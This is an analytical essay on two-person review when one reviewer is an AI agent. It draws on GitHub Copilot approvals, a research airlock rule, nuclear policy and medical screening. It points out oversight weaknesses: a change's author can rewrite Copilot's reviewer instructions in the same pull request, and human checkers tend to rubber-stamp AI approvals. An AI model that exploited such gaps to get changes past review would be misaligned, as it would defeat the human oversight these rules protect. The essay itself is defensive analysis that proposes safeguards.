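When GitHub counts required approvals, it in effect treats a person and the AI they directed as one party. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests, and if a person asks Copilot to write a change, that person's approval doesn't count toward the requirement either.

But in August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent. In its September announcement, GitHub didn't specify whether Copilot's approval counts for those pull requests. If it does, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that one person requested, one Copilot session wrote and another approved. The two sessions may not be copies of one model, because users can choose the agent's model. Even so, no second person would have looked at the change, which is what the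 2022 setting was meant to prevent.

There is also a weakness in independence of compromise. A company can give Copilot written instructions for its reviews, and GitHub has Copilot read them from the version of the code that contains the proposed change. This lets developers test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets whoever writes the change rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. A sensible precaution would be to use the file setting so that Copilot's approval never counts for changes to its own instructions.

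The karectl project's *ADR-0010 — Two-Person Review Rule* (2025) counts an agent as one reviewer but requires the other to be a person. The rule covers researchers' requests to release their results through a controlled exit, the "airlock". The agent always reviews first, and nothing is released until a human checker approves it. The checker must not belong to the research project or have submitted the request. If the agent escalates a request, only a senior checker can review it.

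The rule is weakest in what it requires of the person. If the agent objects, the checker must carry out a full review, but if the agent approves, the checker may accept its findings without examining each item again. Human effort therefore goes mostly to requests the AI has already flagged, and a wrongful approval could get through with little human review. karectl does record which choice the checker made, so an auditor can see when no independent check took place. The rule's stated benefits are a clear audit trail and less work for checkers on low-risk requests, which have more to do with accountability and effort than with catching the agent's errors.

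US nuclear weapons policy requires human action but does not specify who belongs to a two-person team. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in executing such a decision. One officer acting alongside an AI might satisfy the wording of either text, since both concern human involvement and neither specifies how many people must be involved.

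The two-person rule itself is stricter. The reliability program that certifies team members is designed for people, and the separate technical review for software would admit an AI only as equipment, not as a team member.

### When approval becomes a formality

The strongest argument against pairing every AI with a person is the volume of requests. If the company's agents made 1,000 deletion requests a day, an administrator who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to approve them, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to find out what an archive contains. Nearly all the requests will be proper, so the administrator will learn that approving them is almost always right.

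If the administrator properly examines one in ten of the requests the AI has approved and signs the rest without checking them, the administrator can catch at most a tenth of the AI's wrongful approvals. If the AI wrongly approves 1 percent of improper requests, at least 0.9 percent get past the pair. Two fully independent approvers with that error rate would let through 0.01 percent, so the human-AI pair lets through at least 90 times as many. A second AI from another developer that examined every request could easily catch more ordinary mistakes than this administrator.

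Waiting for human approval also slows work, which puts pressure on organizations to drop it. When Copilot's coding agent proposes a change, GitHub by default holds back the automated tests until a human approves the run, because the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step. GitHub acknowledged the risks but explained that the approval slows down work on the agent's code. It did not claim that people were approving runs without looking, so this example does not show that the approval was worthless.

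The human partner may also get worse with time. Sánchez reports on four Polish centers where doctors began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 percent in the three months after. Something else may have caused the drop, and no other study in the review tested for such a loss of skill. If the loss is real, an administrator who has approved an agent's requests for a year may be a weaker check than on the first day.

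One way to handle the volume is to concentrate human attention on the cases that need it most, as MASAI did. But MASAI used the AI's own score to choose those cases, so examinations that the AI wrongly scored as low risk got less human attention. In a retrospective study of the software version that MASAI used, the AI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0 percent of the interval cancers, which are the hardest to catch. The other interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

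The company can avoid this by choosing cases for human review according to the harm they could do. Whether a deleted archive can be restored depends on the storage system, so nobody has to ask the model. If only five of the 1,000 daily requests are irreversible, an administrator can spend half an hour on each. The other 995 can be approved automatically, with a period in which anyone can undo the deletion.

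Accountability alone doesn't solve the problem of volume. An administrator who signs 1,000 requests a day is formally responsible for all of them but can't realistically prevent a bad one, so the company has someone to blame but little extra protection. To check for this, the company could occasionally send the administrator an improper request marked as approved by the AI, and count how often the administrator refuses it.
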